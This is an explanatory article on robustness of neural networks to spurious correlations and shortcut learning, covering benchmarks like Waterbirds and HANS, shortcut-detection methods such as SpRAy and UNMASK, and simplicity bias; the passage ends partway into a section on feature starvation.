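# Robustness of deep neural networks to spurious correlations, and whether large language models inherit it

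## What does it mean for a neural network to be robust to spurious correlations?

A machine-learning model is robust to spurious correlations if it keeps giving right answers when a feature that accompanied those answers in its training data no longer does. Deep neural networks are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples. A network can learn to recognise cows partly by the grass under them. It will then do well on ordinary photographs of cows but fail on a cow at the beach. Researchers have found such failures in image recognition, medical diagnosis, hiring software and language processing. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from much broader material than most earlier networks did, but researchers still disagree about how far that protects them.

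### Training, testing and distribution shift

The ordinary way to train a network is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A developer gathers n examples, each an input x with its right answer y, and picks a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong the network's output f(x) is. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as possible:

L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

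This formula does not depend on how the network gets from x to its answer. If one network uses the animal's outline and another uses the colour of the ground, and their average losses are equal, ERM ranks them equally.

A network might also do well on its training examples by memorising them. To rule that out, developers split the collection at random, train on most of it and measure accuracy on the rest. Because the split is random, the test examples come from the same source as the training examples (the technical term is "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Accuracy measured this way is called in-distribution accuracy, and most published scores are of this type.

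Shuffling the data discards information, and it is "not something that Nature does for us", as Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) put it in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They illustrate the loss with handwritten digits. The original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST, the popular dataset based on it, mixes the writers so that the training and test sets resemble each other. After the mixing, we can no longer tell from the data which patterns hold for every writer and which hold only for some.

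When a network is used outside the laboratory, the source of its inputs changes. Hospitals buy new scanners, and people photograph cows in unfamiliar places. Any such difference between the training data and later data is a distribution shift, and accuracy on the later data is out-of-distribution accuracy. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the shift, because the same network can classify blurred photographs well and photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds badly.

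### Core features, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A core feature is one that determines the right answer by the definition of the task, such as the animal's shape when the task is to name the animal in a photo. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between some other feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but may not hold where the model is used. For example, grass may be correlated with cows in the training photos. A model that bases its answers on such a link is using a shortcut.

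*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It starts with all the decision rules a network could implement. Only some of these fit the training data, and only some of those also pass a held-out test from the same source. The rules that fail the test have overfitted. Of the rules that pass, a few still work as the developer intended when conditions change, and the others are shortcuts. Shortcuts are therefore harder to notice than overfitting, because they pass the routine held-out test.

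In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or going by location. All three pass a held-out test with the same layout. The network had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to random guessing once location stopped predicting the answer. It was still generalising in a sense, because it applied its rule to pictures it had never seen, so Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut learning as a failure to generalise in the intended direction.

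Psychologists met the same problem a century earlier in a horse. Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, and in 1904 a commission that included a vet and a circus manager correctly found no trickery. Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and expression as the taps reached the right number. "Clever Hans behaviour" is now a common name for shortcut use in machine learning, and a survey of the field by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) is titled *The Clever Hans Mirage*. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) treats the term as equivalent to its own formal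 definition of a shortcut.

### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues popularised a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. The numbers in this version are invented. Suppose a developer has 1,000 photos, half of cows and half of camels. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, and this pattern holds in 95% of the photos. One rule uses only the background, labelling grass as cow and sand as camel. Another uses only the animal's shape. It gets 92% of the photos right whatever the background, and misses the rest because some animals are far away or half hidden.

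| Group | Photos | Background rule: correct | Shape rule: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 475 (100%) | 437 (92%) |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 0 (0%) | 23 (92%) |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 475 (100%) | 437 (92%) |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0 (0%) | 23 (92%) |
| All photos | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

If the loss is the number of mistakes, ERM selects the background rule, which makes 50 mistakes to the shape rule's 80. The background rule also does better on a held-out test set with the same mix of photos. The shape rule does better on a test set with equal numbers from each row, where it still scores 92% and the background rule scores 50%.

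Each of the first four rows is a group of examples that share one combination of right answer and spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which here is 0% for the background rule and 92% for the shape rule. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) draws the same contrast in terms of loss. The average loss weights each group by its share of the data, so a group with 25 photos in 1,000 has little effect on it. The worst-group loss is the highest loss of any group, regardless of the group's size.

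Worst-group accuracy has limits. Someone has to identify the spurious feature before examples can be sorted into groups, and identifying it is often hard for text. Small groups also give noisy estimates. In a group of 25 photos, one mistake lowers accuracy by four percentage points. If the background had matched the animal in all 1,000 photos, the two minority groups would be empty, and their accuracy could not be measured. The definition that Ye, Zheng and colleagues use has a related problem, because it requires the spurious feature to occur with more than one answer. Steinmann and colleagues object that this excludes correlations that are perfect in the data but still spurious.

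### Why "spurious" depends on the task and the place of use

Whether the background rule is bad depends on where the model will be used. If the background matches the animal in a proportion p of the photos it is given there, the background rule scores p and the shape rule scores 92%, so the background rule makes fewer mistakes when p is above 92%. If one fixed camera covers a pasture that only cows can enter and another covers a stretch of desert with only camels, p is 100%, and a developer would be foolish to ignore the background. The background rule becomes a problem when someone moves the cameras, or when the rare cow on sand is the case that matters.

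Whether a feature is spurious depends partly on the task. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds. If the goal is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, water in the background is spurious, but if the goal is to classify by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's features are spurious. Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, as waterbirds really do spend more time near water. Others come from the way people collected the data, for instance if every waterbird photo happened to carry a photographer's signature. More data of the same kind would remove neither correlation, though better sampling could remove the one with the signature.

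In statistics, "spurious" usually means non-causal, but a non-causal correlation can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of moonlight and tides. Neither causes the other, but both follow the phase of the moon, so the brightness of the night could predict the tide fairly well. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed on the subject, only 12 relied on a causal definition. The more common objections to a correlation were that it would fail to generalise (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was one a human would not use (18%), and some papers gave several of these reasons. A correlation can be objectionable for one of these reasons but not another. For example, a metal token that radiology staff place on the patient can reveal which hospital took an X-ray.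 The token can therefore carry real information about the likelihood of pneumonia across a known set of hospitals, even though it is medically irrelevant and useless anywhere else.

Arjovsky and colleagues offer what is probably the most widely applicable definition in this field, which counts a past correlation as spurious if we would not expect later data to show it too. In their numerical example, Y equals a cause X₁ plus random noise of variance σ², and X₂ is a consequence of Y, equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is always X₁, whatever the value of σ². The best linear prediction from both gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 in one source of data and 20 in another, the weights on X₂ are 0.91 and 0.95, so a model that pools the two sources will rely almost wholly on X₂. In a third source with σ² at 0.1, the right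 weight on X₂ would be 0.09. The link between X₂ and Y is genuine in all three sources, but its strength varies, while the link from X₁ to Y stays the same.

Bell and Wang point out that no rule can generalise to every possible distribution, since there is always one in which the correlation it relies on breaks. "Robust to spurious correlations" is therefore shorthand for robust to the breaking of particular correlations, in a stated range of conditions.

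### Four properties that share the name "robustness"

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness in general as a model's capacity to maintain reliable performance "under specified changes in its input data". Which property this describes depends on the change, and four are often discussed: avoiding shortcuts, resisting an attacker, staying consistent under rewording, and staying accurate under distribution shift of any kind. The literature usually makes a coarser division into adversarial and natural robustness, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes. Natural robustness then includes both handling degraded images, such as a blurred photo, and handling unusual backgrounds, such as a beach behind a cow.

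Robustness to blur is different from robustness to spurious correlations because blurring a photo doesn't replace its background. A network that relies on grass to recognize cows may classify a slightly blurred cow in a pasture about as well as any other network. Conversely, a network that relies entirely on shape, and so uses no shortcut, can fail on photos taken at night, when shapes are hard to make out. Low out-of-distribution accuracy is thus weak evidence of a shortcut unless the shift breaks a specific correlation and leaves the core feature intact.

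Adversarial robustness means resistance to inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered, often by changing an image too slightly for a person to see. Geirhos and colleagues regard such attacks as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the changes target patterns that predict the answer but that humans ignore. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that defending against these attacks tends to increase a network's reliance on backgrounds. The usual defence is adversarial training, which alters the training images as an attacker would and teaches the network to answer correctly anyway. Suppose the total amount of change an attacker can make is limited. If the network uses only core features, the attacker can concentrate all the change on them. If the network uses the background too,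 the attacker must divide the change between them, so adversarial training favours using both. The argument is weaker when the limit applies to the largest change in any single feature, because the attacker can then alter the background as well without changing the core features any less.

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained image networks. When noise or blur degraded the pictures, accuracy fell about as much as each network's ordinary accuracy would predict. It fell more than predicted on photos of household objects in unusual settings and from unusual angles. In a test that replaced each background with one from a random class, one strongly defended network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, against 9.7% for the ordinary version. However, adding a colour tint that matched the right answer made networks more accurate under attack, as long as the tint still matched at test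 time.

This tradeoff does not always hold. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) confirms it in many conditions. But it also shows, in a simplified mathematical model and simulated data, that training on attacked examples can reduce reliance on the spurious feature when the correlation is only moderate or the core feature is easy to distinguish. It is not yet known how often real data meet those conditions.

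Consistency matters most for language models because people can ask the same question in many ways. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, define it as a model behaving the same way when its input changes but the meaning does not. Average accuracy can hide inconsistency. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 language models questions from four benchmarks, along with paraphrases they had checked for equivalence. Overall accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but in the worst case the answers to 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others.

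A model whose answers change when a question is reworded is responding to something other than meaning, but a model whose answers stay the same may be too. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains the word "not" will give the same answer to every rewording that keeps the "not", whether or not that answer is right. Likewise, the background rule in the table will return "camel" for all twenty pictures of one cow on sand taken from different angles. The results in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) probably include a real case. Four of the 34 language models have the same scores as one another on each of the six multiple-choice benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Most likely, each of the four picked the same option number every time, in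 which case no rewording could have changed an answer.

### Two senses of "inherit"

Developers rarely build a language model from scratch for one task. They usually pretrain a model to predict a very broad collection of text, then adapt it through further training or instructions in the prompt. A pretrained model that serves as the base for many uses is called a foundation model. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which introduced the term, warned in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that all the adapted models inherit the defects of the base. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) uses "catastrophic inheritance" to describe harm in later tasks that comes from biased pretraining data. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) suggests that adapted models might also inherit greater robustness to shift. Language models inherit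 robustness in this sense if pretraining gives them something that survives adaptation and helps when a correlation in the new task breaks.

"Inherit" can also mean that language models share the weaknesses of earlier networks. No weights pass from an old image classifier to a chatbot, but both are trained to minimise average loss on data full of human habits, so a language model may repeat the earlier networks' shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues took this view in 2020, judging that pretraining had not solved the problem in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models that are tiny by present standards. The two questions need separate evidence because the answer to both could be yes. Broad pretraining could make a model better at recognising a cow on a beach but still leave it inclined to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

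## How can one tell that a model is using a shortcut?

A model that uses a shortcut can still pass an ordinary held-out test, so researchers look for shortcuts by changing the mix of examples, the source of the data, or the input itself. Some of these methods show only that a dataset contains a cue that could answer many of its questions, while others show that a model fails when the cue points to the wrong answer. The most direct evidence comes from changing only the cue and checking whether the model's answer changes.

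### Scoring each group separately

If researchers already suspect a particular feature, they can sort the test examples into groups and score each group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this with a dataset called Waterbirds, which they built while developing a training method that raises worst-group accuracy. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. A network then had to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type had the matching background:

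| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

With ordinary training (ERM), a standard image network averaged 97.3% on new images but scored only 60.0% on its worst group. The average follows the training mix, in which waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images, so a network could get 40% of them wrong and lose less than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues found similar gaps in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and in MultiNLI, a large natural language inference (NLI) dataset on which they fine-tuned BERT:

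| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Entailed, neutral or contradictory | Negation word in the hypothesis | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

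Scoring the training examples by group would not have exposed the problem. All three networks classified at least 99.9% of them correctly even in the worst group, because a large network can memorise a few exceptions and still use the shortcut on new examples. A developer therefore needs enough unseen examples from the rare groups to give a stable score. Sagawa and colleagues could make as many as they needed by pasting more birds onto mismatched backgrounds.

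Most developers don't have enough of the rare examples that break a spurious correlation to test a model on them reliably. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) examined this problem by training image networks on nine versions of five datasets. Eight of the versions had 1,000 images each, and the validation set, which a developer uses to choose between models, held only two images from each minority group. In one version, made of tissue slides, average accuracy over the four groups was 75.0% on the validation set but 55.3% on a balanced test set of 6,800 slides.

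A network can also score low on one group without using a shortcut. The group may contain more mislabelled or unusual examples, or the network may have seen too few examples from it to learn what they look like. A fairer comparison keeps the core feature the same, for instance by showing the same birds on both backgrounds. Even then, the result can depend on the dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts that did best on one benchmark could do poorly on another, and concluded that some of the benchmarks do not meaningfully measure how well the methods work.

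### Testing at a new site

A test at a new site does not require anyone to name the shortcut in advance. The best-known early case comes from chest X-rays. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia, using images from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against about 1% of the others. This meant that simply ranking patients by hospital gave an AUC of about 0.86. (AUC is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.)

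Zech and colleagues tested whether networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays were relying on which hospital an X-ray came from. The networks could easily have learned to recognise the hospital, since a network trained to do so was right more than 99.9% of the time. A pneumonia network trained on X-rays from two hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, the network did better on new X-rays from those hospitals but not on those from Indiana, as one would expect if the extra accuracy came from recognising the hospital.

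COVID-19 detectors had a similar problem. Developers often took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed that such a detector could have an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Their heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, or the edges of the picture, where there is no lung tissue.

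The experiment with disease rates is stronger evidence than the fall at Indiana, because scanners, patients and diagnostic criteria may all differ between hospitals. Delzer and Bender made an even cleaner comparison using tissue slides from two hospitals, one with a pink tint and the other more purple. They trained a network to detect breast cancer that had spread. In the training data, 98% of the healthy slides had one tint and 98% of the cancerous slides had the other. The network scored 99.0% on validation slides with this mix, but 55.3% on slides from the same two hospitals in equal proportions, and 9.2% on the worst group. New equipment could not explain the fall, because the hospitals were the same.

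Good results at a new site are only partly reassuring, because the new site may share the correlation. If hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a network that recognises portable scans may do well at every hospital.

### Hiding part of the input

NLI allows a different kind of test because each question has two parts, a premise and a hypothesis, and neither should be enough to answer it. A model shouldn't be able to tell whether "the man is asleep" follows from a premise it hasn't seen. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for about 67% of the examples in SNLI, an earlier NLI dataset, and about 53% in MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about a third on either dataset. The same year, Adam Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model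 on ten NLI datasets, and it beat that baseline on most of them.

The cues, known as annotation artefacts, came from how people wrote the examples. Crowdworkers saw a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. An easy way to write a false sentence is to negate something, so words such as "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. For true sentences, writers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

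Gururangan and colleagues then removed the test questions that the hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly. Leading NLI models of the time, which saw both sentences, scored around 85% on the full SNLI test set but around 70% on the remaining questions. This drop suggests that some of their accuracy came from the artefacts. But the remaining questions may also be harder for other reasons, since the filter removes straightforward examples as well as those with cues.

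A hypothesis-only score measures how well a model could predict a dataset's labels using only cues in the hypothesis. A model that sees both sentences may not use those cues, an objection Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger made in 2022 in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A dataset can also pass the hypothesis-only test and still contain a cue that appears only when the sentences are compared, such as the number of words they share.

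### Challenge sets on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

Shared words are the subject of HANS, a test that Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019. In ordinary NLI data, a hypothesis that reuses the words of its premise usually follows from it. HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs in which the hypothesis always reuses the premise's words, but follows from it only half the time. One pair works like this:

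- Premise: "The doctor was paid by the actor."
- Hypothesis: "The doctor paid the actor."

Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap will answer "entailment". But in the premise, the actor is the one who paid, so the hypothesis does not follow. A model has to use the grammar of the sentence to get this right.

HANS also tests two narrower versions of the same shortcut. One is to accept any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The other is to accept any complete clause of the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not say that the artist slept. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four recognised nearly every true entailment but scored far below 50% on the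 pairs that were not entailments.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ran HANS again on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining. They trained each model on MultiNLI three times, and these are the averages:

| HANS examples | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Not entailed: same words | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Not entailed: unbroken run of words | 1.4% | 30.2% |
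| Not entailed: complete clause | 5.3% | 40.7% |

BERT's overall score of 52.4% is close to the 50% a model would get by answering "entailment" every time. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI questions was 84.6% and varied by only about 0.2 points between training runs. On the first type of non-entailed pair, however, the standard deviation between runs was 9.8 points, which is larger than the average score on those pairs. Models that score almost the same on familiar data can therefore differ a good deal in how they treat a misleading cue.

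Scores this far below 50% are more informative than a score near it. A model confused by the grammar might guess, but these models chose the same wrong answer almost every time. Some doubt remains about whether they were counting shared words, because HANS sentences come from templates and do not look much like MultiNLI text. A model that answered "entailment" for any odd sentence would get the same scores. A good score, in turn, shows only that a model avoids the shortcut the examples were built to expose. For example, RoBERTa mostly avoided the first trap but fell into the second about 70% of the time.

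### Small edits to real examples

Contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoid artificial templates by making small changes to real test examples. Experts edited examples from ten existing datasets by hand, changing as little as possible but usually enough to change the right answer. Models did worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by as much as 25 percentage points on some datasets.

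Suppose an NLI example has the premise "The museum is open every day" and the hypothesis "The museum is not open on Mondays". The right answer is "contradiction". Adding "except Monday" to the premise changes the right answer to "entailment". A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction answers "contradiction" both times, so it gets only the first version right. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues also reported how often a model got every version of an example right.

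The opposite edit removes the suspected cue without changing the right answer. If the model's answer changes, it was probably relying on the cue. Researchers also test large language models this way, by removing words. For images, a program can search for the smallest realistic change that makes a network switch its answer, and a person can then look at what changed. Delzer and Bender describe a network trained to recognise smiles in photos where a bold watermark usually accompanied a smile. To switch the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the program made the watermark bolder and left the mouth as it was.

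Any test that edits the input can change more than intended. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and painting over a background can leave edges that no camera would produce. The model may then fail because it has never seen anything like the edited input. Delzer and Bender note that networks behave unpredictably on images unlike their training data, and that a careless search for edits that change the answer will find nearly invisible noise, which doesn't show which concepts the network uses. A useful control is an equally large edit that leaves the cue in place. If accuracy falls just as much, losing the cue probably didn't cause the original drop.

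Contrast sets that keep the text natural reduce this problem, but they take experts time to write and cover only the changes those experts think to make. For example, if the experts don't suspect that sentence length matters, they won't write examples that vary it.

### Searching for shortcuts in images

Automated searches are meant to find cues that nobody suspected. The main one that Delzer and Bender evaluated is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. It begins by making a heatmap for every image. The method behind the heatmaps divides the network's output f(x) among the pixels, giving each pixel xᵢ a relevance score R(xᵢ) so that the scores add up to the output:

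f(x) = Σ R(xᵢ)

SpRAy then groups similar heatmaps. If a network recognises most horses by their shape and some by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo, the second set of heatmaps should form its own cluster. Someone can look at that cluster and work out what the images have in common. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag shortcut in a real case.

Delzer and Bender already knew the spurious feature in each of their datasets, so they could check whether SpRAy sorted the images correctly. Four of the datasets came in two versions with different group sizes. The last column of this table shows the share of images that SpRAy labelled correctly in the group where it did worst, and covers only the versions for which SpRAy gave usable labels.

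| Dataset | Spurious feature | Versions with usable labels | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Brightness of the background | 2 of 2 | 82% |
| Smiling faces | Boldness of a watermark | 1 of 2 | 20% |
| Tissue slides | Tint from the hospital | 1 of 2 | 65% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 1 of 1 | 63% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 0 of 2 | None |

The results were consistently accurate only for the synthetic squares. In the usable version of the smiling-faces data, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group that actually contained ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could have reached the same result.

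This was a severe test because most of the minority groups had only ten images. The watermark was also harder to detect than the copyright tag, because every photo had one and only its boldness varied. Some of the apparent errors may have been real shortcuts. SpRAy grouped some tissue slides by a black bar across the image and some portraits by background colour, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check whether these were shortcuts. A cluster of heatmaps is best treated as a sign of a possible shortcut, which still needs to be tested on the model.

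### Searching for shortcuts in text, and checking that the model uses them

Ravuru and Srivastava combine a search with such a test. Their system, UNMASK, looks for shortcuts in text classifiers without human labelling. On MultiNLI it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, read 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels. It proposed 625 surface patterns and wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
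2. The system merged near-duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched its description. GPT-4o rewrote faulty code. This left 172 patterns.
3. A statistical test compared how often each answer occurred with and without each pattern. The association had to appear in one part of the data and again in another. The system ranked the patterns that passed and kept ten.
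4. The system then turned to the classifier. It took examples where a pattern was present but its usual answer was wrong, and checked whether the classifier gave that answer more often than it did when the pattern was absent.
5. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern and keep the right answer. The code confirmed that the pattern had gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new version without being told the intended answer. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated answer by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant.

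All ten patterns passed the fourth step for both BERT and RoBERTa. The fifth step confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in all three training runs. So a classifier can favour an answer when a pattern is present even when the pattern is not the cause. Six of the ten patterns are shown here. The odds ratio is the odds of the associated answer when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

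| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
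| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

A strong correlation in the data need not lead to a shortcut in the model, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence of this, is weak support for it. BERT may well use this cue, since the average fall of 7.4 points is larger than the 6.7 points that counted as a shortcut in the row above. The two results were classified differently because the test had only 27 edited examples for the last pattern, against 75 for the other. By Ravuru and Srivastava's own calculation, a test that small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

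The results on film reviews better show why the fifth step is needed. The statistical test picked out words such as "stupid" and "excellent", which do predict whether a review is negative or positive. Rewriting reviews without these words, while keeping their overall opinion, changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. None of the 13 patterns that could be tested counted as a shortcut. These words express the reviewer's opinion, so they are part of the task, but statistics alone could not have separated them from spurious cues. This check used only one model and one training run.

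The method depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that the system had accepted and judged that 94 kept the right answer. It is harder to ensure that an edit removes the cue. In one published example, the hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because "no one" knows the style. The edited version says that they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The code treats this version as free of negation because "cannot" is not on its list of negation words. But a classifier that has learned to associate negation with contradiction could still respond to it, so the measured effect may be too small. The effect of a single pattern can also be overstated, because when an example contains several patterns, the system removes them together and the fall in probability reflects them all.

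It is hard to tell from MultiNLI how well UNMASK would find an unknown shortcut, because shared words, negation and sentence length were already well known there, and GPT-4o had probably read about them. Its instructions even mention word overlap and length ratios as examples of what its code could measure. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, is a somewhat better test. Human annotators had marked whether each comment mentioned any of eight identities, such as Muslim or Black. Without seeing those marks, UNMASK found patterns covering six of the eight, missing only "male" and "female". It also found three patterns outside the annotations, including frequent use of "you".

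Insults such as "idiot", another of the three, had the largest effect of all. Removing them, along with any other patterns in the same comment, lowered the probability BERT assigned to "toxic" by about 67 percentage points. But an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that responds to it may be using a core feature. The edits can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person has to judge whether it should depend on that pattern.

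UNMASK also cannot find cues that can't be written as a short piece of code. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and writing style as examples. If most of the toxic comments in a dataset came from arguments about one football club, a classifier could learn to associate the whole topic with toxicity, and no list of words or count of punctuation marks would fully capture that association.

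## Why do networks learn the shortcut when a better feature is available?

Sometimes the shortcut is the best rule the training data offer, as in the cow and camel table. But in Waterbirds, the bird always determines the right answer, and the network still relies heavily on the background, which is less predictive. Researchers attribute this to the order in which networks learn features and the ability of large networks to memorise exceptions.

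### Simple features come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how simple a feature is in artificial data by counting the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that gets the best accuracy the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

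Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which every feature predicted the answer perfectly, but one could separate the classes with a single cut and each of the others needed four. They tested which features a network used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, so that it no longer matched the answer. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple feature was removed from the data.

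In an image version of the experiment, each input was a handwritten digit stacked on a small photo. One class paired a zero with a car and the other paired a one with a truck, so either the digit or the photo was enough to tell the classes apart. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Swapping the photos did not change their answers, although a network trained on the photos alone got 95.4% right.

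Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple feature so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature still allowed 100%. The networks kept relying on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples, despite a search over learning rates and other settings. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even on new examples that resemble the training data. The networks got at least 98% of their training examples right, which the simple feature alone could not have achieved, so they had probably memorised some of the examples it could not classify correctly.

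The core feature is harder to learn in an XOR task, where the answer depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input is useful alone. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that ordinary training learns a simple linear shortcut before it learns the XOR rule. When the shortcut is present, a number of examples that would otherwise be enough to learn the rule is no longer enough.

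It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary photos, because nobody can count the boundary pieces needed to recognise a bird by its shape. The bias may also be less extreme than it first appeared. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the digit-and-photo task using the top-ranked components of what a network learns, and found that networks do learn from the photo. This fits other evidence that networks often learn a core feature but underuse it.

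### How one learned feature starves another

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns first, but not why learning the others then stalls. A model with two weights can show why. The core feature x₁ equals the answer y, which is +1 or −1. The spurious feature x₂ is 3y in 95% of the examples and −3y in the other 5%, the exceptions. Its larger magnitude makes it easier to learn.

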